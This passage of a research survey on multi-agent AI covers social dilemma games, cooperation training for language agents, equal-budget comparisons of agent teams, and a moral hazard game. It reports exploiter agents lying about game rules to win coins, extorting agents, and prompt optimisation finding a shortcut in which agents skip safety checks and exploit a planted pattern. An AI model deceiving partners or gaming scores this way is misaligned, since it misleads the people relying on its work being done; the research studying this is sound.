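$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o_t^i)\right]}{T}$$

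- Efficiency, $U$, is the group's total reward per step. The accompanying text calls it an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps.
- Equality, $E$, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same.
- Sustainability, $S$, is the average time at which agents collect rewards, where $t^i$ is the average for agent $i$. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady picking gives about 500. If the agents pick steadily but have taken every apple by step 200, it is about 100.
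- Peace, $P$, is the average number of agents not in time-out. $I(o_t^i)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

A single agent alone in the orchard learned to harvest sustainably, but groups went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes of training, they had become so good at picking that they began to strip the orchard. At the worst point, they stripped it about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they increasingly used a beam to put one another in time-out. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples survived, and efficiency rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the final sustainability was considerably lower, which supports this explanation.

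The group was therefore about as efficient at the end as at the start, but the agents had gone from wandering about harmlessly to shooting at one another. The peace measure captures this difference. Perolat and colleagues add that nobody could have detected such changes without the four measures and their other analyses. That is true of the shooting, but the collapse is visible in the group's total reward. Efficiency, equality and sustainability are all calculated from records of who earned rewards and when, while peace requires other information.

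Equality can make successful specialisation look unfair. Suppose seven agents play Cleanup, three of them eat 58 apples each, and the other four eat none. There are 12 pairs of agents whose returns differ by 58, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 1,392. The total harvest is 174 apples, so

$$E = 1 - \frac{1392}{2 \times 7 \times 174} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The split is close to the one in Mao and Perrault's trained team, where some agents kept the river clean so that others could eat. But the result would also have been 0.43 if three agents had driven the other four out of the orchard. Perolat and colleagues saw something similar on maps with walled regions, where the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples.

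Whether a low equality score matters depends on who is rewarded for the apples. Mao and Perrault trained every agent on the team's total reward, so a cleaner lost no reward by not eating. If the seven agents each worked for a different owner, four owners would get nothing. Specialists also complicate the sustainability score, because an agent that never eats has no average time of eating, and researchers have to decide how to count it.

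### Testing with unfamiliar partners

These measures describe a group as it is and don't show how its members would do with other partners. Melting Pot, the collection of games that includes Cleanup and Commons Harvest, is designed to test this. Developers train agents on a game and then place them in test scenarios with partners they did not meet in training. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as measuring generalisation to new social partners.

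A tester could place an agent that has learned only to eat in a group where nobody cleans. If it keeps looking for apples, the orchard stays bare, showing that its earlier success depended on cleaners. A tester could also place a cleaner among agents that never clean and see whether it keeps cleaning indefinitely. Mao and Perrault used two of Melting Pot's games but evaluated the agents in the teams they had trained in, so their results don't show how the cleaners and eaters would cope in other groups.

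To choose good scenarios, testers need to know what the agents gain by being selfish. A Schelling diagram shows this by plotting the average reward for each of two kinds of behaviour against the number of agents that choose it. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to check that their games, which are designed to run faster, are social dilemmas. Perolat and colleagues drew one for agents late in training. Agents that used the beam always earned more than those that didn't, but the group earned most when seven agents did not use it.

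### What ordinary training does to language agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three two-player games. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and neutral labels for the moves. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide items they value differently, without communicating.

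In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages before splitting ten coins. In each round, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, each player gets a share proportional to their request. When both request all ten, each gets five, so the players earn 50 and 5, an average of 27.5. When the player with the winning hand takes all ten, the players earn 100 and 0, an average of 50. Both therefore do better over many rounds if they tell the truth about their hands and let whoever has the winning hand take all the coins.

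With ordinary GRPO, in which each agent trains on its own reward, every model that Piche and colleagues tried became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents honestly reported their hands, which would have seemed cooperative to anyone who read only their messages, but then asked for all the coins.

Training each agent on the sum of both rewards produced cooperators, but greedy agents could exploit them. The remedy that Piche and colleagues propose is Advantage Alignment, an existing method that they adapted to language models. It replaces agent 1's advantage in round $t$, $A_t^1$, with

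$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

Here $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. Suppose a generous move has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner, with $\beta$ = 1 and no discounting. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to +1, the move's credit is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, and training makes generosity more likely. If they add up to −1, perhaps because the partner has been greedy, the credit is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and training makes generosity less likely. An agent trained this way learns to be generous only when things have gone well for it.

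If $\beta$ is too large, agents can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, so Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play. Training requires the partner's advantages, but the trained agent acts only on what it can observe.

These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, with eight training runs per method:

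| Agent trained with | Partner trained with | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Own reward | Summed rewards | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

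With a cooperative partner, a greedy agent earned 50.6 and a cooperator earned 49.9. These rewards are almost the same, although only the greedy agent exploits its partner.

The figure of 41.6 for Advantage Alignment is an average over eight runs, two of which failed and ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. On average, the method's agents also earned more than the unconditional cooperators they played with, so the successful agents were not simply cooperative.

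### Testing whether an agent can be exploited

Testing an agent with a fixed set of partners reveals only the weaknesses those partners happen to exploit. To search for other weaknesses, Piche and colleagues freeze the agent and train a new one against it with ordinary GRPO. The new agent is trained only to raise its own reward, so it may learn to exploit any weakness the frozen agent has.

They first tested GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new agent, based on a 7B model, began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split, partly by lying about the rules. In one case, the new agent had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock. The new agent wrote that scissors beat rock, so it should have the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, the new agent learned similar tricks after about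 150 steps.

The new agent found no such weakness in frozen Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate with them. The table above suggests it did so because greed earns less against these agents than cooperation does. A greedy agent earned 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, while two Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 each.

An agent that always defects is hard to exploit, so passing the test means little unless the agent also cooperates with willing partners. One attacker's failure also doesn't prove that a better attacker would fail. The training method may not carry over easily to other models. All three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B with the settings chosen for Qwen ended in malformed output.

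### Learning to cooperate from varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies small recurrent networks with a 128-number memory, which play only the prisoner's dilemma, over 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The news site VentureBeat mistakenly described the agents as language models when it reported in 2026 that researchers at Google had obtained cooperation without a special objective, by training against a varied pool of opponents.

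Each agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy is a set of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents aren't told which kind of opponent they face.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with a standard actor-critic method and with their own method, which chooses moves using a network that predicts the rest of the game. The learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both methods. They ended up defecting if training included no fixed strategies. They also ended up defecting if they were told at the start which opponent they had, even though the opponents were just as varied. To learn to cooperate, agents therefore need both varied opponents and a reason to work out how their opponent behaves.

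The explanation that Weis and colleagues give is surprising, because it relies on extortion. An agent that has learned to adapt to its opponent within a game is open to an opponent that makes cooperation its best reply while keeping the larger share. They tested this in stages:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, and it learned to adapt to each one during the game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
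3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

The last stage was less reliable with the actor-critic method, where some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

The extorting agents also show how little one can learn about an agent from its own reward. With Weis and colleagues' own method, an extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round, close to the 1 that an honest cooperator earns with a cooperative partner. Without checking the opponent's reward, one could easily take it for a cooperator that makes a few mistakes.

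Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers can reproduce these results with standard methods such as GRPO. The paper doesn't test GRPO or language models, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train language models against current and earlier versions of the same models. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the models became greedy in every run. But earlier versions of one agent are probably much less varied than random strategies, so this result doesn't refute Meulemans's claim. A direct test would also train the language models against the random strategies.

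### Strategies for hundreds of agents

Piche and colleagues tested language models only in two-player games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by having models write strategies as computer programs. They prompted the models without training them, so their results show how existing models respond to instructions, not the effects of reinforcement learning.

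Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were prompted for strategies with either a collective attitude, described with words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. They described each strategy in words and then translated it into code. Each model produced 512 strategies for each attitude and game, for a total of 9,216 programs. Developers can read and test the programs before anyone uses them, and running them requires no further calls to the model.

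The three games each lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a bonus if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that grows back more slowly if they take too much.

To compare strategies, Willis and colleagues computed a behavioural fingerprint for each program. In a four-player game, between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, which gives four possible observations per round. Over seven rounds, a player can face 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 histories. The fingerprint is the program's rate of cooperation after each history, averaged over 30 trials because some programs make random choices. It can distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a program that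 stops cooperating when others defect, even if both earn the same in a cooperative group.

The fingerprints showed that the models responded to the same instruction with different strategies. In the public goods game, the collective strategies of Claude and GPT cooperated after 68% and 67% of histories, but Gemini's after only 39%. Gemini's were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated. However, a fingerprint from a short game with four players may not predict how a program behaves in a group of 256, the largest size that Willis and colleagues tested.

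They then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' programs play in groups, and each user compares results with one other user chosen at random. The user copies the other's choice with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the user's own payoff and $\pi_j$ the other's, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 50%, and with the largest possible gap it is 73%. Users also occasionally switch at random. These are the averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% for the lowest possible total payoff and 100% for the highest.

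| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in every game, and welfare was low. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them consist entirely of cooperators, who do well and attract imitators. Larger groups still did worse when imitation was made stronger or weaker.

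Low welfare isn't always due to selfishness. In the common pool game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies, which were programs meant to serve the group, reached only about 50% of the possible welfare.

Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 also changes the incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back $2/n$ of it in a group of $n$. The player therefore loses 0.5 by contributing in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64, so the incentive to be selfish is almost twice as strong in the larger group. The programs take the multiplication factor as an input, so researchers could rerun them in groups of 64 with a factor of 32 instead of 2 to bring the loss back to 0.5. If selfish strategies still took over, the cause would have to be the size of the group and not the larger loss from contributing.

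## Separating the benefit of interaction from the benefit of extra computation

A larger group also uses more computation, which can raise its score even if the agents never exchange a message. Suppose five copies of a model debate a question for two rounds and do better than one copy that answers once. The debate may have helped, or five attempts may be better than one. Comparing the debate's result with a majority vote on the five first answers takes little extra computation and helps separate the two explanations, because the agents write those answers before they read anyone else's.

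*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine published studies that compared teams of agents with other methods. In one of them, covering 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%. A vote on five answers reached 74.7% and used fewer tokens than the debate. In eight of the nine studies, the baselines sampled several answers or had a matched budget, and teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below them. In the ninth, which compared systems of roughly similar cost, teams scored 2 points higher. These averages don't describe teams in general, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

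### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues, who compared credit rules in the search for planted contradictions, turned this kind of test into a scale, the equal-budget ladder. It expresses a group's cost as a number of independent agents:

$$n_B = \frac{k}{c_1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens the group generates on a task and $c_1$ is the average number that one agent generates alone. The independent agents run the same model, and each receives the information that one member of the group would have. If $Y$ is the group's accuracy, the levels are:

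- Level 1: $Y > V(1)$, the accuracy of one agent.
- Level 2: $Y > V(n_B)$, the accuracy of a majority vote among $n_B$ independent agents.
- Level 3: $Y > T(n_B)$, the chance that at least one of $n_B$ independent agents is right, known as pass@n.

A group reaches a level only if statistical tests confirm that level and all those below it. At level 1, the single agent answers once at its usual length, so the comparison does not equalize computation, despite the ladder's name.

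The token count also leaves out what agents read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi includes reading in a formula for debates in which $K$ agents read one another's latest messages over $T$ rounds. The total cost equals that of

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of a lone agent's tokens that it generates rather than reads. Five agents debating for three rounds write 15 responses. If $r$ is 0.5, their total token use equals that of 35 independent answers. Reading a token usually costs less than generating one, so a fair budget lies somewhere between 15 and 35.

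### Why choosing among answers cannot beat pass@n

The proof that pass@n is an upper limit takes four steps:

1. Let $n$ agents answer a question independently, and let any rule choose one of their answers. The rule may count votes, compare the agents' confidence or use a judge that reads all their reasoning.
2. If every answer is wrong, the chosen answer is wrong.
3. The rule can therefore be right only when at least one answer is right.
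4. Averaged over questions, the chance of that is pass@n, so no such rule can be right more often.

If an agent answers question $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, all $n$ agents fail with probability $(1-p_x)^n$, and

$$T(n) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_x\left[(1-p_x)^n\right]$$

A majority vote selects one of the separate agents' answers, so a group that beats pass@n also beats the vote. On some questions, the group's chance of being right must exceed the chance that at least one of $n_B$ separate agents is right. If the group's members differ from the separate agents only in exchanging messages, the exchange must be the cause of the improvement.

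When a group of four agents uses the same token budget as nine independent agents, each member generates more than twice as many tokens as an agent working alone. Some of the group's gain could then come from longer thinking rather than interaction, and pass@n over shorter attempts doesn't account for this. A hint in the group's prompt could also produce a gain that doesn't come from interaction.

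To illustrate the levels, suppose an agent alone generates 4,000 tokens and a group generates 20,000, so $n_B$ is 5. The group is right 75% of the time.

| Information | One agent | Vote of five | pass@5 | Group's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts | 60% | 68% | 99% | 2 |
| The facts are split | 10% | 1% | 41% | 3 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that every question is equally hard and that the vote succeeds when at least three agents are right. With shared facts, pass@5 is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%, which leaves almost no room for a group to do better. With split facts, it is only $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. But if the group with split facts needed 60,000 tokens to reach 75%, the same budget would be enough to run 15 agents. The limit would then be pass@15, which is 79%, and the group would drop to level 2 because it scored below that.

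### When every agent has the same information

He et al. tested three existing methods on six benchmarks in which every Qwen3.5-9B agent received the whole task, and none reliably beat the vote. The methods were debate, a shared message board called DeLM, and AOrchestra, in which a coordinator delegates subtasks. Debate and DeLM ran with 4 to 16 agents.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores ranged from 2.1 points below the vote to 2.2 above it. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, debate scored 17 points below the vote, AOrchestra 36 below and DeLM 51 below. The setup may explain part of the gaps for AOrchestra and DeLM, because only debate made every agent submit a final answer. In the other two systems, an agent that had not yet recorded an answer contributed nothing.

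The result was similar with a larger model. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents scored 89.9% on GPQA-Diamond after two rounds of debate, 4.9 points below pass@n, and did not reliably beat even one agent. A 27B reviewer that chose among the answers of 9B agents did beat the vote on all four benchmarks where He and colleagues tried it. But that reviewer was a stronger model than the agents, and a 9B reviewer clearly beat the vote on only one of the four.

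The ladder has no level for a single agent that uses the group's whole budget on one long attempt. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares such an agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same allowance of thinking tokens, and the tests used models from three families. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

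Their explanation comes from information theory. A team's messages $M$ are computed from the full context $C$, so they can't contain more information about the right answer $Y$:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models use long or noisy contexts imperfectly, so a team that filters the context may do better. The argument also holds only if one agent has all of $C$.

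### When the facts are split

HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), removes that requirement. In each decision, the facts that everyone has point to a wrong option, while the members' private facts together point to the right one. Groups built from 15 different models did much worse than single agents with all the facts. The agents often failed to disclose their private facts, though they could combine facts once someone had disclosed them.

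He and colleagues ran groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents on HiddenBench. The margin is the group's accuracy minus pass@n, in percentage points:

| What members exchange | Accuracy | $n_B$ | Margin | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a board | 36.9% | 8.6 | −33.1 | 2 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | +10.9 | 3 |
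| All private facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 | +19.0 | 3 |
| Private facts only, word for word | 95.9% | 6.2 | +31.0 | 3 |

Forwarding facts word for word also reached level 3 with a 9B model (a margin of 16.0 points) and a 35B model (18.1 points). It worked better than forwarding the facts with comments attached, because some comments contained misleading arguments. In the debates, members mostly passed on conclusions they had drawn from partial facts.

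Reaching Level 2 means little here. The board group reached it despite being wrong almost two times out of three, because separate agents mostly vote for the wrong option. Level 3 is much harder to reach because there are only three options, so at least one of six or more agents often picks the right one by luck.

But even level 3 doesn't show that the task needs a team, because a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2%, about the same as the best group. A developer who can put every fact into one prompt has little reason to use four agents. The result matters when one agent can't be given all the facts, for example because the material is too long.

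DocSweep, another test by He and colleagues, has that form. Its answers are spread over more documents than one agent is allowed to open. Four 27B agents that divided the reading according to a designed scheme scored 93.0%, 75.9 points above pass@n. The margin is this large partly because He and colleagues kept only questions that a single agent nearly always failed.

### Hubs among identical agents

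In another HiddenBench experiment, each of the four agents could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read every fact. He and colleagues call such an agent a hub. Allowing transfers raised accuracy by 18 points:

| Organisation | Accuracy | $n_B$ | Margin | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 49.6% | 20.3 | −30.0 | 2 |
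| Transfers allowed | 67.7% | 21.3 | −12.4 | 2 |
| Transfers and a planning round | 82.2% | 18.3 | +3.7 | 2 |
| Hub assigned by the designers | 86.3% | 11.3 | +13.0 | 3 |
| Prompt written by the model from the rules | 87.9% | 9.2 | +20.5 | 3 |

The last row covers 56 of the 65 tasks and uses a separate batch of independent agents, so it is only roughly comparable to the other rows.

None of these groups were trained. The agents organised themselves, but the rules encouraged them to form a hub because only an agent with every private fact could post an analysis, which everyone then received. The model described the same kind of hub when it wrote a prompt from the rules alone, before any group had played. The result also depends on the model. Qwen models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters and GLM-4.5-Air formed no hubs, and gpt-oss-120b formed them in 4.5% of runs.

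The self-organised groups stayed at level 2 partly because organising was expensive. With a planning round, about two thirds of their tokens went on negotiating transfers and waiting. To separate accuracy from cost, He and colleagues split the difference between the margins of two groups, $X$ and $R$, into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(Y_X - Y_R)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{\left[T(n_R) - T(n_X)\right]}_{\text{cost}}$$

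The designed hub's margin is 25.4 points higher than the margin of the group with transfers but no planning. Better answers account for 18.7 of those points, and the smaller budget accounts for the other 6.7.

### What training added

He and colleagues also trained groups to share facts, though by imitation and not by reinforcement learning. They used SplitBench, their own set of tasks in the HiddenBench format, with 501 for training and 196 for testing. A program selected opening messages in which a member listed all its private facts and took no position. The model trained on those messages, and a second generation trained on the shortest acceptable messages from the first. These are the margins over pass@n of untrained agents:

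| Model | Untrained | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −49.8 | −7.7 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 | −2.8 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.9 | +20.1 | +28.4 |

The 4B groups used a longer form of debate than the other two. The first generation of 9B agents did no better than the untrained model when working alone with every fact (92.6% against 92.7%), but in the longer debate its groups gained 17.7 points on tasks that both the trained and untrained models could solve alone. The training therefore improved how agents pooled facts, not how well they reasoned from them. With the 27B model, the second step reduced the groups' token use from 9.6 agents' worth to 6.4 without making them more accurate.

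He and colleagues emphasise that this training used no answer labels. But the program checked for full disclosure, which these tasks require. The groups therefore learned a habit the designers had already identified, rather than having to discover it from a team reward.

On PlanBench, a set of block-stacking problems, the gain is harder to attribute to the group. Four generations of training raised the accuracy of a group of four 9B agents from 61.3% to 95.0%, but the accuracy of a single agent's first draft also rose, from 37.1% to 67.2%. The experiment did not include a comparison with agents trained alone.

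### How many examples a team needs to learn

A team can also differ from a single agent in how much training it needs. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, derive upper bounds on the number of training samples required to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward. They divide a response into $K$ consecutive segments, with one agent and one reward per segment, and average the rewards. They assume bounded rewards and weights, limited response lengths, policies that change smoothly with their weights, and samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bounds are

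$$N_{\text{one}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{indep}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{dep}} \sim \frac{K^2\sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ measures the trainable capacity of the single agent, such as the size of its adapter, and $d_i$ that of agent $i$. The second bound applies when each segment's reward depends only on that segment, and the third when it also depends on earlier ones. If four agents each have a quarter of the single agent's capacity, the team's bound is a quarter of the single agent's when the segments are independent, and 16 times as large when they are not.

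Designers can also treat dependent segments as independent and accept some error. If the invented rewards differ from the true reward by at most $\alpha$, the bound requires $\varepsilon > 2\alpha$. In the four-agent example, the team keeps its advantage as long as $\alpha$ is below roughly a quarter of $\varepsilon$.

Small experiments found effects in the same direction. Su and Wu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B agents on school mathematics. Two agents learned faster than one when each solved a separate problem, but more slowly when one wrote the reasoning and the other wrote the answer.

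The proof's setting matches real teams only loosely. A planner, a coder and a tester depend on one another, and they often share one pass-or-fail reward that doesn't divide into segments. If every agent has a full-sized adapter, the advantage for independent segments disappears. The factor of $K^2$ also depends on the proof's assumption that the agents are trained one after another, with each stage accurate to within $\varepsilon/K$. A team trained jointly is mathematically one policy with the combined capacity of its members, so the single-agent argument applies to it and gives a bound without that factor. Because these are upper bounds, a larger one doesn't prove that a team needs more samples.

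The bounds also do not address the ladder's comparison, because they count training samples rather than the tokens a trained team uses, and because every agent in the main model receives the full prompt.

### What a level does not reveal

A group can beat independent agents without its members learning anything from each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a four-option task with the facts split among them. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among 30 separate answers scored only 1.0% with about the same number of tokens. But when messages from unrelated tasks replaced the real ones, the group scored 24.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

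This is probably because separate agents nearly always chose the wrong option that the shared facts favoured, and irrelevant messages disrupted that choice. When all four partners also favoured the wrong option, an agent abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with irrelevant messages. The comparison isn't exact, because the version with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens. It also tests the vote rather than pass@n, but irrelevant messages could have the same effect at level 3 if separate agents are almost never right. Replacing the real messages with irrelevant ones would be a useful check on any group that reaches that level.

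The ladder also rates the group as a whole. If a hub reads three useful facts and one that changes nothing, all four members belong to a level 3 group. Finding out which members helped requires removing one message at a time and running the rest again.

A level also doesn't show whether the exchange was desirable. On HiddenBench, agents should share every private fact. If the four agents worked for different companies and the facts were confidential, the same messages would be a leak, but the group would still reach level 3.

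## Good results reached by the wrong process

An outcome is the result that a score measures, such as whether a program passes its tests. The process is the work that designers expect to produce that result, such as a tester running the code before approving it. A team can get a good outcome without following this process. For example, if the coder happens to write correct code, the program passes its tests even when the tester approves it without running it.

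Skipping a step does no harm if the score covers everything the developer wants and conditions stay the same. The process matters when conditions may change, because a shortcut that works now can fail later. It also matters when someone relies on the step itself. For example, a company that promises customers a review of every program breaks that promise if the reviewer reads nothing, even if all the programs work.

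### Effort that nobody sees

Checking is often work that costs one agent something and mainly benefits another. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 under the name "moral hazard in teams". Suppose two workers split their output equally, and an hour of extra care costs one of them 3 and adds 4 to the output. The team would gain, but the careful worker would get back only 2. In general, if member $i$ receives a share $\alpha_i$ of the output $Y$ and effort $e_i$ costs $c_i(e_i)$, more effort is good for the team but bad for the member when

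$$\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i} < c_i'(e_i) < \frac{\partial Y}{\partial e_i}$$

Holmström showed that if effort is hidden and team members divide exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it generally makes everyone work as hard as would be best for the team.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned the problem into a text game, usually for two agents. It has four stages:

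1. **Observation.** Each agent reads its own case, a list of options with a public value for each. One option is unsafe, but the agent doesn't know which.
2. **Work.** The agent either answers a simple question about its own case for a reward, or pays to find out which option in its partner's case is unsafe.
3. **Note.** An agent that has checked can post a warning on a shared board.
4. **Final choice.** Each agent picks an option in its own case. The right choice is the most valuable safe option, and the team succeeds only if both agents choose correctly.

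In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe. The agent should pick the option worth 8, but unless it is warned, it has no stated reason to avoid the unsafe one.

The score for an episode is

$$R = 0.35\,L + 0.15\,F + 0.50\,T - 0.10\,Q$$

where $L$, $F$ and $Q$ are the shares of agents that answer their own question correctly, make the right final choice, and check. $T$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 otherwise. If agents choose correctly only after a warning, these are their individual payoffs, with the first agent's payoff first:

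| | Partner checks | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

With this penalty for checking, an agent does best to check if its partner is more than 90% likely to check too. The main version of the game is therefore more a problem of trust than of selfishness. Holmström's problem appears in full when the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.30, because both agents then do better if both check, but each could gain by no longer checking.

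Understanding the payoffs did not determine how models behaved. In a version with a scripted partner, Malenfant varied the focal agent's share of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to checking at almost exactly the share where checking began to increase its own reward. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet it checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lowered its own reward.

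### A shortcut that prompt optimisation found

Malenfant then used GEPA, which improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. The model reads scored records of its own attempts and proposes new instructions, and GEPA keeps the versions that score better. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The program that generated the cases always made the most valuable option the unsafe one. Muse had found this pattern, which is visible in the scores from many cases but not in any single case. All three of Muse's optimised prompts contained a rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the next one. Two agents that follow this rule and also answer their own questions can score 1.00, whereas two that check and warn each other score 0.55.

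Malenfant froze the prompts and changed the relationship between an option's value and its safety to confirm what the prompts relied on. Value and safety were unrelated in the balanced version, while the least valuable option was unsafe in the reversed version.

| Policy | Original: success | Checking | Balanced: success | Checking | Reversed: success | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, original prompt | 22.2% | 51.1% | 89.1% | 86.7% | 100% | 85.2% |
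| Muse, optimised | 100% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, original prompt | 77.8% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Opus, optimised prompt that checks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus, two other optimised prompts | 100% | about 1% | 12.5% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fall to zero follows from the rule. In the reversed version the most valuable option is always safe, so an agent that takes the second most valuable is always wrong.

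The rows for the original prompts are harder to interpret. Opus succeeded every time in the reversed version with almost no checking, because an agent that ignores safety and takes the most valuable option makes the right choice in that version. The change of pattern can't explain why Opus stopped checking, since an agent can't tell which version it is playing before it decides. The figures for the original version come from a separate set of runs, which probably differed in some other way. The comparison between the optimised prompts is cleaner. It shows that one model, given three prompts that all earned perfect scores, used two different processes, only one of which still worked after the pattern changed.

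Malenfant planted the pattern, so the experiment shows that optimisation can replace a process with a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real tasks.

None of this involved changing weights. Malenfant did train the weights of smaller models, but with different targets. Imitating scripted games in which agents checked, warned and chose correctly raised SmolLM3-3B's success rate from 0.9% to 64.7%. The same training raised Qwen3-0.6B's rate of checking from 0.4% to 74.5%, but the model succeeded only 0.7% of the time. The reinforcement learning runs gave 85% of the reward for matching the scripted action, so they did not encourage the shortcut. No one has tested whether training weights on the game's own score would produce the shortcut, although that score would reward it just as strongly.

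### Rewarding checks that change the result

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, also optimises prompts, but it changes the evidence behind each revision. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of cases, the procedure makes four versions that look identical but differ in which of the two most valuable options is unsafe. No rule based on the visible values can solve all four.
2. It plays each version with the agent checking, and again with the agent answering its own question instead.
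3. It subtracts the best score without the check from the score with it. The agent's credit is the smallest of the four differences, or zero if that is negative or if the agent doesn't check in every version.
4. It practises checking, warning and using a warning separately before combining them.

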